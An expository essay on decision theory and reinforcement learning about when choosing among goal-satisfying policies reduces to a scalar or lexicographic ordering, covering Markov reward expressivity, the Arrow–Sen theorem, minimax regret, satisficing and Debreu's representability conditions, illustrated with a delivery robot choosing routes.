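# Choosing among policies that all meet a goal: when the choice reduces to a scalar or lexicographic ordering

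## The question and the terms needed to state it

Decision theorists, planning researchers and control engineers all face the problem of choosing one course of action when several would reach a goal. The most familiar method gives each course of action a number and picks the one with the highest. Another ranks criteria by priority and uses a later one only to break ties. Some ways of choosing fit neither pattern. Representation theorems give conditions on an agent's preferences or choices under which the agent can be described as maximising a number, or a list of numbers compared in order.

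### What a goal leaves open

In classical AI planning, a program works out in advance a series of actions that will lead to a state with a required property, called the goal. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) objected that a goal only divides possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, and so provides "no basis for choosing among alternative plans that ensure achievement of goals". Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel on the way, and some of them are worse for the monkey than some outcomes without bananas. Planning programs of the time often used an ad hoc scoring function to choose among plans. Wellman and Doyle's main objection to this practice was that there was no account of what the scores were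 supposed to measure.

They also found that little about an agent's preferences can be inferred from its goals alone. They define a goal as a property that the agent likes at least as much as its absence, all else being equal. Given a set of goals, one outcome counts as at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals leave out. The last condition is so strict that the goal does not rank two plans that both get the bananas, one in a minute and one in an hour, because they differ in something the goal does not cover. Wellman and Doyle concluded that anyone who wants a unique choice has to add information about what else matters and how much.

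Viability theory, a branch of the mathematics of dynamical systems, has a similar gap. It looks for controls that keep a system, such as a fishery or an economy, within set limits. Aubin (1982) explains in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* that this generally yields a set of workable controls for each state of the system rather than a single one, so something else must pick from the set. Optimal control theory does so by scoring each possible path and choosing the best, which presupposes a decision maker, information about the future and a decision made once and for all at the start. Aubin describes an alternative in which the system keeps the control it has inherited until it reaches a limit, and only then looks for another. This could be described as minimising the change in control, but the ranking of controls would then depend on the control already in place, so it would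 fall short of a fixed standard of better and worse.

*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) gives a discrete-time version that shows where the remaining freedom of choice comes from. It models two fished species, using hake and anchovy off Peru as the worked case, and requires a minimum stock and a minimum catch of each in every period. The procedure starts with all states that are acceptable now, removes those from which no acceptable fishing effort leads to a remaining state, and repeats until a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of efforts keeps the fishery acceptable forever. At each state in the kernel, the viable effort for a species lies between a floor, below which the catch is too small, and a ceiling, above which the next period's stock is too small.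 The next state must also be in the kernel. The fishery manager still has to choose among the efforts that meet these conditions.

A selection problem arises only when the goal leaves slack, meaning that more than one policy meets it. In robotics, *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses the term "family of viable control policies" for all the policies that avoid failure forever from every state where that is possible. It also describes a limiting case in which each state allows exactly one safe action. Only one deterministic policy is then viable, so there is nothing to select.

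### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot must bring a parcel to an office by noon with probability at least 0.95, and three routes meet this requirement. They differ in how much battery they use and how much they disturb pedestrians, and less of each is better.

| Route | Battery use | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 3 |
| North-minus | 41 | 3 |
| South | 25 | 9 |

North-minus is the same as North except that it wastes one unit of battery. The units are arbitrary, and there is not yet an exchange rate between battery and disturbance.

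In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the standard description of such a setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that shrinks later rewards. For the robot, a state might record its position, the time and the charge left. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state it can reach, possibly involving chance. A "route" here is therefore a policy, because it includes what the robot does when a van blocks the street. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

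The goal of arriving by noon comes before any reward, so it helps to separate the two. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) does this by defining the environment as the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, and the objective as a separate object that ranks the policies in that environment. A goal is cruder than an objective in this sense, because it is a condition that a policy either meets or fails. A viable policy is one that meets the goal. Any single trip either ends by noon or does not, so the robot's goal of arriving by then "with probability at least 0.95" is a condition on the policy that produces the trips.

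A menu is the set of policies available in one decision. This morning the robot's menu is {North, North-minus, South}; if roadworks close North, it is {North-minus, South}. A selection rule C assigns to every menu M a set C(M), which contains the one or more policies in M that the agent may choose.

Many selection rules use a ranking. A complete ordering is a transitive ranking in which any two options can be compared, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Mathematicians call a complete ordering a total preorder, and Wellman and Doyle use that term, as do Subramani and colleagues. A partial ordering is also transitive, but some pairs of options may not be comparable.

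Without a rule for trading battery use against disturbance, these two criteria give only a partial ordering of the robot's policies. North is better than North-minus because it uses less battery and causes the same disturbance. By the same criteria, South is neither better nor worse than either of them. South and North are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, South would also be better than North-minus, because North is.

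A designer can then complete the ordering to reach a choice. One way is a scalar representation, a function u that gives each option one real number such that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when A is better than B. If the designer wants to rank North first, South second and North-minus third, u can assign them 3, 2 and 1. A lexicographic representation gives each option a list of numbers and compares the lists on the first entry, using later entries only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. With disturbance first and battery second, North and North-minus tie with a disturbance of 3, battery puts North ahead, and South comes last with a disturbance of 9. Reversing the priorities puts South first. With only three routes, single numbers can always reproduce the ranking given by the lists, so the two representations differ in what they can rank only for richer sets of options.

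### Why one menu settles nothing

For one fixed menu M, the robot's choice always maximises some number. To see this, let u be 1 for every policy in C(M) and 0 for every other policy in M. The policies with the highest u are then exactly the ones the rule permits.

The construction works for any rule. If the robot picks North-minus, a route that is worse than North on one criterion and better on none, then u assigns 1 to North-minus and 0 to North and South, and the robot is "maximising u". Someone had to know the choice before writing down u, so u neither explains the choice nor predicts the next one.

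The same trick works with rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, for any policy in any Markov decision process without a reward function, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Their proof gives a reward of 0 for every action the policy might take in a state and −1 for every other action. The policy therefore always earns a total of 0, which is the highest possible. If it is deterministic, it is also the only optimal policy, apart from policies that differ from it only in states it never reaches. A policy that uses chance can tie with policies that behave differently. If the robot tosses a coin at the depot to choose between North and South, both turnings get a reward of 0, so always going North is just as good as tossing the coin.

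So merely saying that an agent maximises something, or has a reward function, rules out almost nothing. The claim becomes informative when the representation must do more than label one choice, and there are three such requirements.

One requirement is that a single ranking should serve many menus. The labels 1 and 0 apply only to this morning's menu, and a new menu would allow new labels. If we fix the numbers in advance, the trick stops working. For example, no single ranking fits a rule that picks North when only North and South are available, but picks South when North-minus is also available.

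Another demand is that the ranking extend to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Wellman and Doyle note that when plans influence outcomes only probabilistically, an agent needs preferences over these distributions as well as over outcomes. The size of the scores then matters as well as their order. Suppose North, South and North-minus score 3, 2 and 1, and the agent ranks lotteries by their average score. A fair coin toss between North and North-minus averages 2, the same as South. If North's score rises to 10, the three routes keep their ranking, but the coin toss now averages 5.5 and beats South. A ranking of the routes therefore does not determine the ranking of lotteries over them, and whether lotteries should be ranked by average score needs a separate argument.

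The remaining requirement is that the numbers come from rewards given at each step. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), so the reward for crossing the market square must be the same whether or not the robot crossed it earlier, unless the state records that. The reward in the proof by Skalse and colleagues already has this form, so the restriction makes no difference when the target is one policy. But a designer may instead want to mark several policies as acceptable, or to rank policies in a particular order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some sets of acceptable policies and some rankings have no Markov reward.

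### Matching the choice and matching the ranking

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two senses in which a reward function can "represent" what a designer wants. In the weaker sense, the designer's desired policy must be optimal under the reward function. They call this version of the problem rather trivial, since every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. In the stronger sense, the reward function must reproduce the designer's ranking of all policies.

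The 0 and −1 construction shows how much the two can differ. It puts the chosen policy on top and ranks every other policy by how often, and how early, it departs from that one. Suppose two faulty versions of the North policy go wrong at the same corner, one making a harmless detour of ten steps and the other taking a single step into a crowd. The detour collects ten penalties and the collision one, so the reward ranks the collision higher. Abel and colleagues make a related point using a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square, although most designers would care about the difference.

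A small example from Skalse and colleagues shows how much stronger the second reading is. The agent starts in state A or B with probability one half each, each action determines the next state, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to A, always go to B, stay put, and switch every time. The construction above can make any one of them the unique best policy, but only 12 of the 24 ways to rank the four without ties come from any reward function.

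Whatever the rewards are, the value of "go to A" plus the value of "go to B" equals 1.5 times the value of "stay" plus 0.5 times the value of "switch", because both sides count the same visits to the same states and actions. The two "go" policies therefore cannot both rank above "stay" and "switch", or both rank below them, which rules out eight rankings. The unequal weights on "stay" and "switch" rule out four more.

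Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger reading for a practical reason. In a complex setting such as robotics, nobody can expect to find the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly to steer the search towards better ones. Subramani and colleagues compare whole rankings for the same reason. The argument is good for agents that learn by trial and error over a vast space of policies. It is much weaker for a robot that looks up three routes in a table and scores each exactly, because the robot's choice depends only on the top of the ranking. The stronger reading can also require preferences the designer doesn't have. Few people have a view on which of two useless policies is worse, and Abel and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer specify only a partial ordering.

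Even for the robot with its table, though, the lower ranks matter once the available routes change. If the only instruction is "North is best" and roadworks close North, the robot has no basis for choosing between North-minus and South. A full ranking of the three routes would have settled that choice.

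## When choices from different menus reveal an ordering

A designer who cannot look inside an agent has to infer its ranking from its choices. Any choice from a single menu fits a ranking that labels whatever was chosen 1 and everything else 0, so the designer needs choices from overlapping menus, where the same policy appears alongside different alternatives. An agent with one fixed ranking has to treat that policy consistently across those menus. The economist Amartya Sen defined this consistency precisely with two conditions, called alpha and beta.

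Under alpha, if a rule selects a policy from a menu, it must still select that policy after other policies are removed from the menu. In symbols, if M is a subset of N, and x belongs to both M and C(N), then x belongs to C(M). The robot breaks alpha if it selects South from all three routes but only North from {North, South}.

If a rule selects both x and y from a menu, beta requires it to select both or neither when options are added to that menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a group that has narrowed three restaurants within walking distance down to two and cannot decide between them. If the group then finds that it has a car and can reach two more restaurants, it must keep both finalists or drop both.

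### The Arrow–Sen theorem

Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, states the theorem that links these conditions to an ordering. It applies to any rule that selects at least one option from every non-empty menu drawn from a finite set. Such a rule satisfies alpha and beta if and only if there is a complete ordering whose top options in each menu are exactly the ones the rule selects. Kenneth Arrow proved a version in 1959 using a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sen showed in 1971 that this axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together.

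To prove one direction, suppose the rule picks whatever comes top in a complete ordering. An option that is at least as good as everything in a large menu is at least as good as everything in any smaller menu drawn from it, so alpha holds. If x and y both come top of a small menu, they are tied, so a larger menu containing both has either both at the top or neither, and beta holds.

The other direction builds the ordering from choices between pairs. Option x counts as at least as good as y when the rule selects x from {x, y}, whether or not it also selects y. Any two options are then comparable, because the rule has to select something. For transitivity, suppose that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, and consider what the rule selects from {x, y, z}.

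- If it selects y, alpha requires it to select y from {x, y}. It selects x there too, so by beta it must also select x from the three.
- If it selects z, the same argument applied to {y, z} shows that it also selects y, and therefore x.

Either way the rule selects x from the three, and by alpha it selects x from {x, z}, which is what transitivity requires.

From larger menus, too, the rule selects exactly the options that rank highest in this ordering. By alpha, any option it selects from a menu is at least as good as every other option there. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in the menu, and let z be an option that the rule selects. By alpha, the rule also selects z from {x, z}. It selects x from that pair too, because x is at least as good as z, so by beta it selects x from the full menu.

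If a rule always selects exactly one option, beta holds trivially, and Dean points out that alpha alone then guarantees an ordering without ties. So a robot that must always choose one route and satisfies alpha behaves as though it had a complete ranking, even if its designer thinks some routes are incomparable.

### Choosing whatever is not beaten

A cautious designer might tell the robot to rule out only those routes that another available route beats, meaning that the other route is at least as good on both battery use and disturbance and better on one. South and North are incomparable, so neither rules out the other. The rule gives these results:

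| Menu | Routes not beaten |
|---|---|
| North, North-minus | North |
| North, South | North, South |
| North-minus, South | North-minus, South |
| North, North-minus, South | North, South |

Removing other routes from the menu cannot make an unbeaten route beaten, so the rule satisfies alpha. It fails beta because it selects both North-minus and South when they are the only options, but keeps South and drops North-minus when North is added.

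By the theorem, no complete ordering fits the table. Such an ordering would have to tie South with both other routes, and so tie those two with each other, but the rule always takes North over North-minus. Breaking beta is still sensible here, because North beats North-minus but not South. To satisfy beta, the robot would have to keep a route that wastes battery or drop South merely because North-minus had a better alternative.

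### Several orderings instead of one

The "not beaten" rule still has a useful kind of consistency called path independence. Splitting a menu into parts, selecting from each part and then selecting from the combined shortlists gives the same result as selecting from the whole menu at once: C(M ∪ N) = C(C(M) ∪ C(N)). An agent with many policies to sort through can therefore shortlist them in separate searches without changing the final result. In economics, Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) cite a result that two-sided markets, such as those between workers and employers, have a stable matching when the participants' choice rules are path-independent.

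In *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting*, Lahiri breaks path independence into alpha, also known as Chernoff's axiom, and outcasting, which requires that removing only rejected options leave the selection unchanged. Outcasting follows from alpha and beta together but does not imply beta, which is why the "not beaten" rule can satisfy outcasting.

Aizerman and Malishevski proved in 1981 that every path-independent rule on a finite set of options is a union of favourites, meaning that there is a list of orderings such that, from any menu, the rule selects the options ranked first by at least one ordering. For the robot's three routes, the two lexicographic orderings are enough: battery first (South, North, North-minus) and disturbance first (North, North-minus, South). From the full menu, the rule selects South and North. From the menu of North-minus and South, it selects both, because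 battery first ranks South higher and disturbance first ranks North-minus higher. The other two menus also match the table.

The orderings need not correspond to the criteria. Suppose the robot has a fourth route, Middle, with battery use of 33 and disturbance of 7. No other route beats it, but it comes second in both of the orderings above. Reproducing the "not beaten" rule now requires a third ordering with Middle at the top. The dissertation *Explorations to refine Aizerman Malishevski's representation for path independent choice rules* works out the smallest number of orderings needed for each such rule.

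This theorem assumes less than Arrow and Sen's, and it also provides less. Each ordering on the list could be represented by numerical scores, but the theorem gives no way to combine the scores or rank one ordering above another, so the list is not a lexicographic representation. The robot in the example has narrowed its options to North, Middle and South but still has to pick one.

### Minimax regret

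Even a list of orderings cannot reproduce a rule that breaks alpha. The standard example of such a rule is minimax regret, which is meant for an agent that does not know the state of the world and has no probabilities for the possible states. The regret of a policy in a given state is the gap between its score there and the best score that any policy on the menu gets there. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across states is smallest.

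Suppose there are two states and three policies, and the goal is never to score below 0. All three policies are viable.

| Policy | Score in state 1 | Score in state 2 | Largest regret, menu {A, B} | Largest regret, menu {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 18 | 0 | not available | 12 |

With only A and B available, the best scores are 15 in state 1 and 12 in state 2. A falls 7 short in state 2 and B falls 6 short in state 1, so the rule picks B. Adding C raises the best score in state 1 to 18. B now falls 9 short there, while A falls only 3 short, so A's largest regret is still 7, in state 2. The rule therefore switches to A, even though C has the largest regret of the three and is not chosen.

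No ordering of the policies produces this pattern. Choosing only B from {A, B} means that B ranks above A, but choosing A when all three are available means that A is at least as good as B. The pairwise choices alone do fit an ordering, with B first, A second and C third, because the rule picks B over A, A over C and B over C.

The problem comes from judging each policy against the others on the menu. An agent without probabilities could instead pick the policy with the best worst-case score. It would then choose B from both menus, because B's worst score is 9 and the others' are 5 and 0. Even under minimax regret, a new policy changes the existing regrets only if it beats the best available score in some state.

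Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of this kind to identify, from behaviour alone, when an agent perceives ambiguity, which roughly means that it lacks definite probabilities for the states. This makes the rule intelligible, but a designer may still not want the robot to change route because of a policy it was never going to use. The designer could instead measure regret against a fixed list of policies, whether or not they are available today. If regret is always measured against A, B and C, their largest regrets are always 7, 9 and 12, and A ranks first on every menu that includes it. The drawback is that the robot may avoid B because of how it compares with an unavailable policy.

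### Satisficing and the order of search

When any viable policy will do, an agent can take the first one it finds. Herbert Simon called this satisficing in the 1950s. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, model it as choice from a list rather than a set, so the order of the options can matter. Their satisficer takes the first option that meets a threshold, or the last option on the list if none does.

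Rubinstein and Salant apply a version of path independence to lists. It requires that choosing from a whole list give the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order. They prove that the rules with this property are exactly those that use a complete ordering of the options and break ties by position. For each group of tied options, the rule either always takes the first on the list or always takes the last. Satisficing is the case with two groups, in which the agent takes the first satisfactory option or, if there is none, the last option on the list.

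An observer's conclusions about such an agent depend on how its search order varies. Suppose the observer sees the menus but not the search orders, and pools every route the robot takes under any possible search order. Rubinstein and Salant show that the pooled choices satisfy the weak axiom, so they come from a complete ordering. For the delivery robot, this ordering has two levels, viable and not viable, which the numbers 1 and 0 represent. North-minus gets a 1, like the other viable routes. The scalar representation is correct, but it doesn't indicate which viable route the robot will take, because that depends on the search order.

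Suppose the robot always checks its routes in alphabetical order. It takes North whenever North is available, and it takes North-minus over South. These choices satisfy alpha, so they look like a strict ranking of the three routes. But renaming South "Bridge Street" would move it to the top of this apparent ranking without changing the route. Consistent choices therefore do not show that the agent or its designer considers one route better than another.

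If the agent examines only part of a long list, adding options can also change its choice. Rubinstein and Salant asked students to imagine editing a law journal with seven papers to choose from and time to read only three. Of the 131 who answered, about 40% said they would read the first three, and only 14% included paper 5. With nine papers, paper 5 would be in the middle of the list, where Rubinstein and Salant suggest it would be more likely to be read. An editor with a fixed ranking of the papers by merit could then choose paper 5 from the nine but miss it among the seven, which would violate alpha.

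Better programming may not remove such effects if the agent has to limit its computation. In separate work, Salant modelled choice rules as simple machines and measured each rule's complexity by the number of internal states its machine needs. He found that every rule simpler than utility maximisation is sensitive to how options are presented. The best trade-off between utility and complexity was a form of satisficing that depends on what the agent has already seen and favours options near the beginning and end of a list.

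### Writing the menu into the options

A defender of orderings can reply that these counterexamples describe the options in too little detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. If the only fruit left in the basket is an apple, she takes nothing. If there is also an orange, she takes the apple. This violates alpha because she chooses the apple from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. But taking the last piece of fruit is arguably a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. If so, Erna has not ranked the same pair of options in two ways.

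Menus can also carry information. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a visitor stays at a friend's house when offered tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the second menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

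Redescribing the options can make the claim that an agent ranks them less predictive. Suppose an agent must choose exactly one policy from each menu containing at least two of A, B and C. The three menus of two and one menu of three allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice, and only 6 of these fit a ranking of the three policies. If the description of each option includes the whole menu, "A from {A, B}" and "A from {A, B, C}" are different options, and no option appears on two menus. Each of the 24 patterns then fits some ranking, so we can't predict any of the agent's choices from the claim that it has one.

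Partial redescription weakens predictions less. If the descriptions record only whether C is available, the agent may have one ranking for menus with C and another for the menu without it. This raises the number of permitted patterns from 6 to 10, including the pattern that minimax regret produces. The regret formula predicts much more, because it gives each policy on each menu a number that anyone can calculate before seeing the choice. So a menu-dependent scalar can be informative, provided that someone specifies in advance how it varies with the menu.

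The philosopher John Broome suggests limiting redescription by counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Erna's two apples pass this test if courtesy is a good reason, whereas a route does not become a different option just because the robot's list was longer that day. The test restores some predictive content, but only by relying on a judgement about which reasons are good, and that judgement has to come from outside the choices, as Sen argued. Alpha and beta could also be confined to menus that leave the agent's information unchanged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* caution that it may be hard to identify those menus without using criteria of the same type.

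Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the options as they are and ask whether choices can be rationalised given an external norm. In Erna's case, the norm would be not to take the last piece of fruit, and she would prefer an apple to nothing whenever the norm allows it. For design purposes this seems better than rewriting the options, because an engineer can state the norm separately and check it.

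Alpha and beta may also be too strict as standards of rationality. In *Rational choice*, Ahmed argues that an agent is rational as long as no sequence of its own choices leads it to an outcome it would have rejected when choosing from all the outcomes available at the start. An agent can meet this standard even if it chooses apples from a menu of apples, bananas and cherries, but doesn't choose apples once the cherries are removed. Ahmed argues that nobody could talk such an agent out of its choices by appealing to its own ends. A failure of alpha shows that no ordering of the options explains the choices, but if Ahmed is right, it does not by itself show that the agent has made a mistake.

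### Testing an agent on overlapping menus

A designer who wants to know whether an agent has an ordering must decide which menus to test. Ten policies give 1,023 non-empty menus, 165 of which contain two or three policies. Dean notes that the theorem requires choices from all menus of these two sizes. Testing only pairs is not enough, because an agent that picks x over y, y over z and z over x has a cycle but still passes alpha and beta on the pairs, since no pair contains another. A designer who tests only pairs and triples also has to assume that the agent behaves the same way on longer menus.

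When only some menus are available, Dean gives a different test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If the agent selects x when y is available, x counts as at least as good as y. If it does not also select y, x counts as strictly better. Some complete ordering fits the data if and only if no chain of these comparisons leads from x to y while another comparison ranks y strictly above x. The test works on whatever menus the robot faced, including those in an irregular log of past deliveries.

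The recording step works only if the designer can see every option the agent would accept. A robot normally takes one route at a time, and not taking South doesn't show that South was worse, since it might be tied with the route taken. Dean observes that if ties are possible and only single choices are visible, any data will fit an agent that is indifferent between all options. The designer can have the software list every route it would accept, or offer the same menu repeatedly in shuffled order. Shuffling also reveals the alphabetical robot, because its apparent ranking changes with the order of the list.

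When we know every option the robot accepts from each menu, failures of beta help distinguish ties from incomparability. A robot that accepts both North-minus and South may regard them as equal or may be unable to compare them. If it drops only North-minus when North becomes available, it did not regard the two as equal.

Failures of alpha have more possible causes, so they need further tests. A comment on the forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests showing the agent all the options before offering it smaller menus, so that the menus give it no new information. If the reversals stop, new information probably caused them. A minimax-regret agent would still reverse its choices, because it measures regret against the options currently available, not those it has seen before. To detect such an agent, the designer can vary the added policy. Adding C, which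 scores (18, 0), to A and B moves the choice from B to A. Adding a policy that scores (14, 0) instead should leave the choice at B, because it does not raise the best score in either state.

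## When an ordering can be written as one number or as a list of numbers

An agent that passes these tests has a complete ordering of the policies. If there are finitely many policies, one number per policy can represent this ordering, because the designer can score each policy by how many others it ranks above.

Counting fails for infinitely many policies, because two policies can each beat infinitely many others without being equally good. If the set is countable, meaning that its members fit into a list x₁, x₂, x₃, … that eventually reaches each of them, a small change repairs the method:

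1. List the options in any order.
2. Give the nth option on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so that the weights never add up to more than 1.
3. Score each option by adding up the weights of all the options that are worse than it.

If x is better than y, everything worse than y is also worse than x, so x's score includes every weight in y's score. It also includes the weight of y itself, so x scores higher. Tied options are better than exactly the same options, so they get the same score.

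Every policy that a digital computer can store is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many such strings. Any complete ordering of these policies, even a lexicographic one, can therefore be represented by giving each policy a single number. But these numbers may be of little practical use, because calculating them requires already knowing the ordering.

### The Cantor–Debreu condition

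Speeds and steering angles can take any value in a range, so no list can contain all of them. The condition for representing an ordering of such an uncountable set by one number goes back to Georg Cantor's work on ordered sets in the 1890s, and Gerard Debreu brought it into economics in 1954. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) states that a complete ordering has a scalar representation if and only if it is "Debreu separable". This means that there is a countable set D of options such that, whenever x is better than y, some member of D is at least as good as y and no better than x.

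Given such a set, the earlier construction needs only a small change. An option gets 1/2ⁿ if it is at least as good as the nth member of D, and another 1/2ⁿ if it is strictly better. If x is better than y, then x never gets less than y on any member of D, and it gets more on the member that lies between them.

Conversely, any scalar representation gives a suitable D. For each pair of rational numbers, D includes one option whose score falls between them, if there is one. Where the scores jump from one value to another with nothing in between, D also includes an option at each end of the jump. There are only countably many jumps, because each contains a different rational number.

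*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) gives a version in which some member of D must lie strictly between any two unequal options outside D. This works only if tied options count as one. If a continuum of viable policies all score 1 and a continuum of non-viable policies all score 0, the scores represent the ordering, but nothing lies strictly between the two groups.

Debreu also showed that if finitely many real numbers describe each option, every continuous complete ordering has a scalar representation, and the scores can be continuous too. An ordering is continuous if options at least as good as y cannot converge to one that is worse than y, and options no better than y cannot converge to one that is better. (The continuity axiom for lotteries is a separate condition.) Continuous scores help an agent that searches by small adjustments, since a small change in the policy makes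 only a small change in the score. A scalar can also represent some discontinuous orderings. For example, scoring viable options 1 and non-viable options 0 represents an ordering that jumps at the boundary.

In larger spaces, continuity may not be enough either. *On non representable preferences* (Arias de Reyna, Estévez Toranzo and Hervés Beloso, 1993) proves that every non-separable metric space has a continuous preference ordering without a utility function. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two points, and it is non-separable if no countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every point. For example, take all infinite sequences of left and right turns, and set the distance between any two different sequences to 1. Because no sequence is close to another, every ordering is continuous, including those that no scalar can represent.

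### Why strict priority can defeat a single score

Debreu's standard example of an ordering without a scalar representation is the lexicographic ordering of the plane. Each option is a pair of real numbers (a, b), higher is better on both, and b matters only when two options have the same a. Suppose some function u represents this ordering.

- For each a, the option (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0). Some rational number r(a) lies between the two scores.
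- If a′ is greater than a, then (a′, 0) is better than (a, 1). The interval for a′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and r(a′) is greater than r(a).
- Every real number a thus has its own rational number. But there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many rationals, so u cannot exist.

The argument also rules out discontinuous scores. It applies equally to the ordering of the open unit square, which *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) uses as an example that fails the separability condition. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticised finance textbooks for claiming that comparability and transitivity guarantee a utility function. He pointed out that a utility function may fail to exist even with a single good. The line has as many points as the plane, so we can relabel the pairs as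 single real numbers and keep the same ordering.

The proof needs a continuum of values of a but only two values of b, so whether a scalar exists can depend on which criterion has priority. Suppose the robot counts the pedestrians it disturbs, D, and measures its battery use, B, which can be any non-negative real number. If disturbance comes first, the score −D − B/(1 + B) represents the ordering, because B/(1 + B) is always below 1 and cannot outweigh one pedestrian. If battery use comes first, the proof applies and no scalar can represent the ordering.

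A single number can distinguish every point in the plane, so the number of options is not what prevents it from giving the whole of a absolute priority over b either. For pairs (a, b) of numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, we can form a score by alternating the decimal digits of a and b. The pair (0.31, 0.97) scores 0.3917 and (0.32, 0.05) scores 0.3025. No two pairs get the same score if we write decimals in the usual way, without endless nines. But ordering pairs by this score compares the first digit of a, then the first digit of b, then the second digit of a, and so on. It therefore ranks (0.31, 0.97) higher, whereas strict priority for a would rank (0.32, 0.05) higher.

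The lexicographic ordering is also not continuous. North has a disturbance of 3 and uses 40 units of battery. If disturbance comes first, a route with a disturbance of 3 + 1/n that uses 25 units of battery is worse than North for every n. As n grows, these routes converge to one that has a disturbance of 3 and uses 25 units, which is better than North.

### Lists of unlimited length

The lexicographic plane needs only two numbers per option. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) showed that any transitive ordering in which all pairs of alternatives are comparable can be represented by giving each alternative a list of real numbers and comparing the lists lexicographically. These lists may have to be transfinite, meaning that more entries follow an infinite sequence of first, second, third and so on. Mathematicians trace the underlying result on ordered sets to Felix Hausdorff.

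One way to build such a list is to give each option one entry for every option in the set. An option's entry for z is 1 if the option is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If x is better than y, then x has a 1 wherever y does, and at the entry for x itself, x has a 1 and y has a 0. So x is ahead at the first entry where they differ. To guarantee a first difference, the entries must be in a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every non-empty group has a first member. A theorem of set theory guarantees that a well-ordering exists but gives no method for finding one.

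Every complete ordering is therefore lexicographic, but a designer learns almost nothing from this, because the list in the construction above is as long as the set of options and only records the ranking in another form. Conversely, comparing lists of real numbers in this way always gives a complete ordering. So an agent has a lexicographic representation of unlimited length exactly when it has a complete ordering.

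Limiting the length of the list makes the claim non-trivial. Varma noted that even a countably infinite list is too short for some orderings. Suppose an uncountable sequence of options keeps improving, and each option has only countably many before it. Along this sequence, the first entry in the list never falls. It can rise only countably often, because each rise passes a different rational number, so it eventually becomes constant. Once it does, the same argument applies to the second entry, and then to each later entry in turn. Since there are only countably many entries, they have all stopped changing by some point in the sequence. After that point the lists are identical, even though the options are still improving.

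The number of levels in each entry also matters. Ten yes-or-no criteria in order of priority can separate 1,024 levels of quality, and reading the answers as binary digits turns the list into one number. A scalar exists for any finite list or ordinary endless sequence of criteria, provided each has finitely many levels. For an endless sequence of yes-or-no criteria, a designer can give "yes" on the nth criterion a weight of 1/3ⁿ, which is more than all later weights combined. A transfinite list may have no scalar representation even with just two levels per entry, as the construction above shows when applied to the lexicographic plane.

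Chipman also gave a condition, the Axiom of Substitution, under which the list has just one entry. *The non-existence of a utility function* (Beardon et al., 2002) proves that an ordering without ties has no scalar representation exactly when it is at least one of four types: long, planar, Aronszajn-like or Souslin. Long orderings include the uncountable sequence just described, and planar orderings contain a part of the lexicographic plane that has no scalar representation. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether Souslin orderings exist. The planar type is the relevant one for an engineer ranking measured criteria.

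### Weights that reproduce priority on a finite menu

On a finite menu, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking exactly. Suppose lower is better on both criteria, as it is for the robot, and let the score be w × disturbance + battery use. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference in disturbance between any two routes, and let R be the largest difference in battery use. Any weight w greater than R/δ reproduces the lexicographic ranking, because less disturbance lowers a route's score by at least wδ, while higher battery use raises it by at most R.

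For the robot's three routes, δ is 9 − 3 = 6 and R is 41 − 25 = 16, so any w above 16/6, or about 2.67, gives the lexicographic ranking. With w = 3, for example, North scores 49, North-minus 50 and South 52. A weight of 2.6 would still put North first, but South would move ahead of North-minus. A designer who cares only about the top choice can therefore sometimes use a smaller weight.

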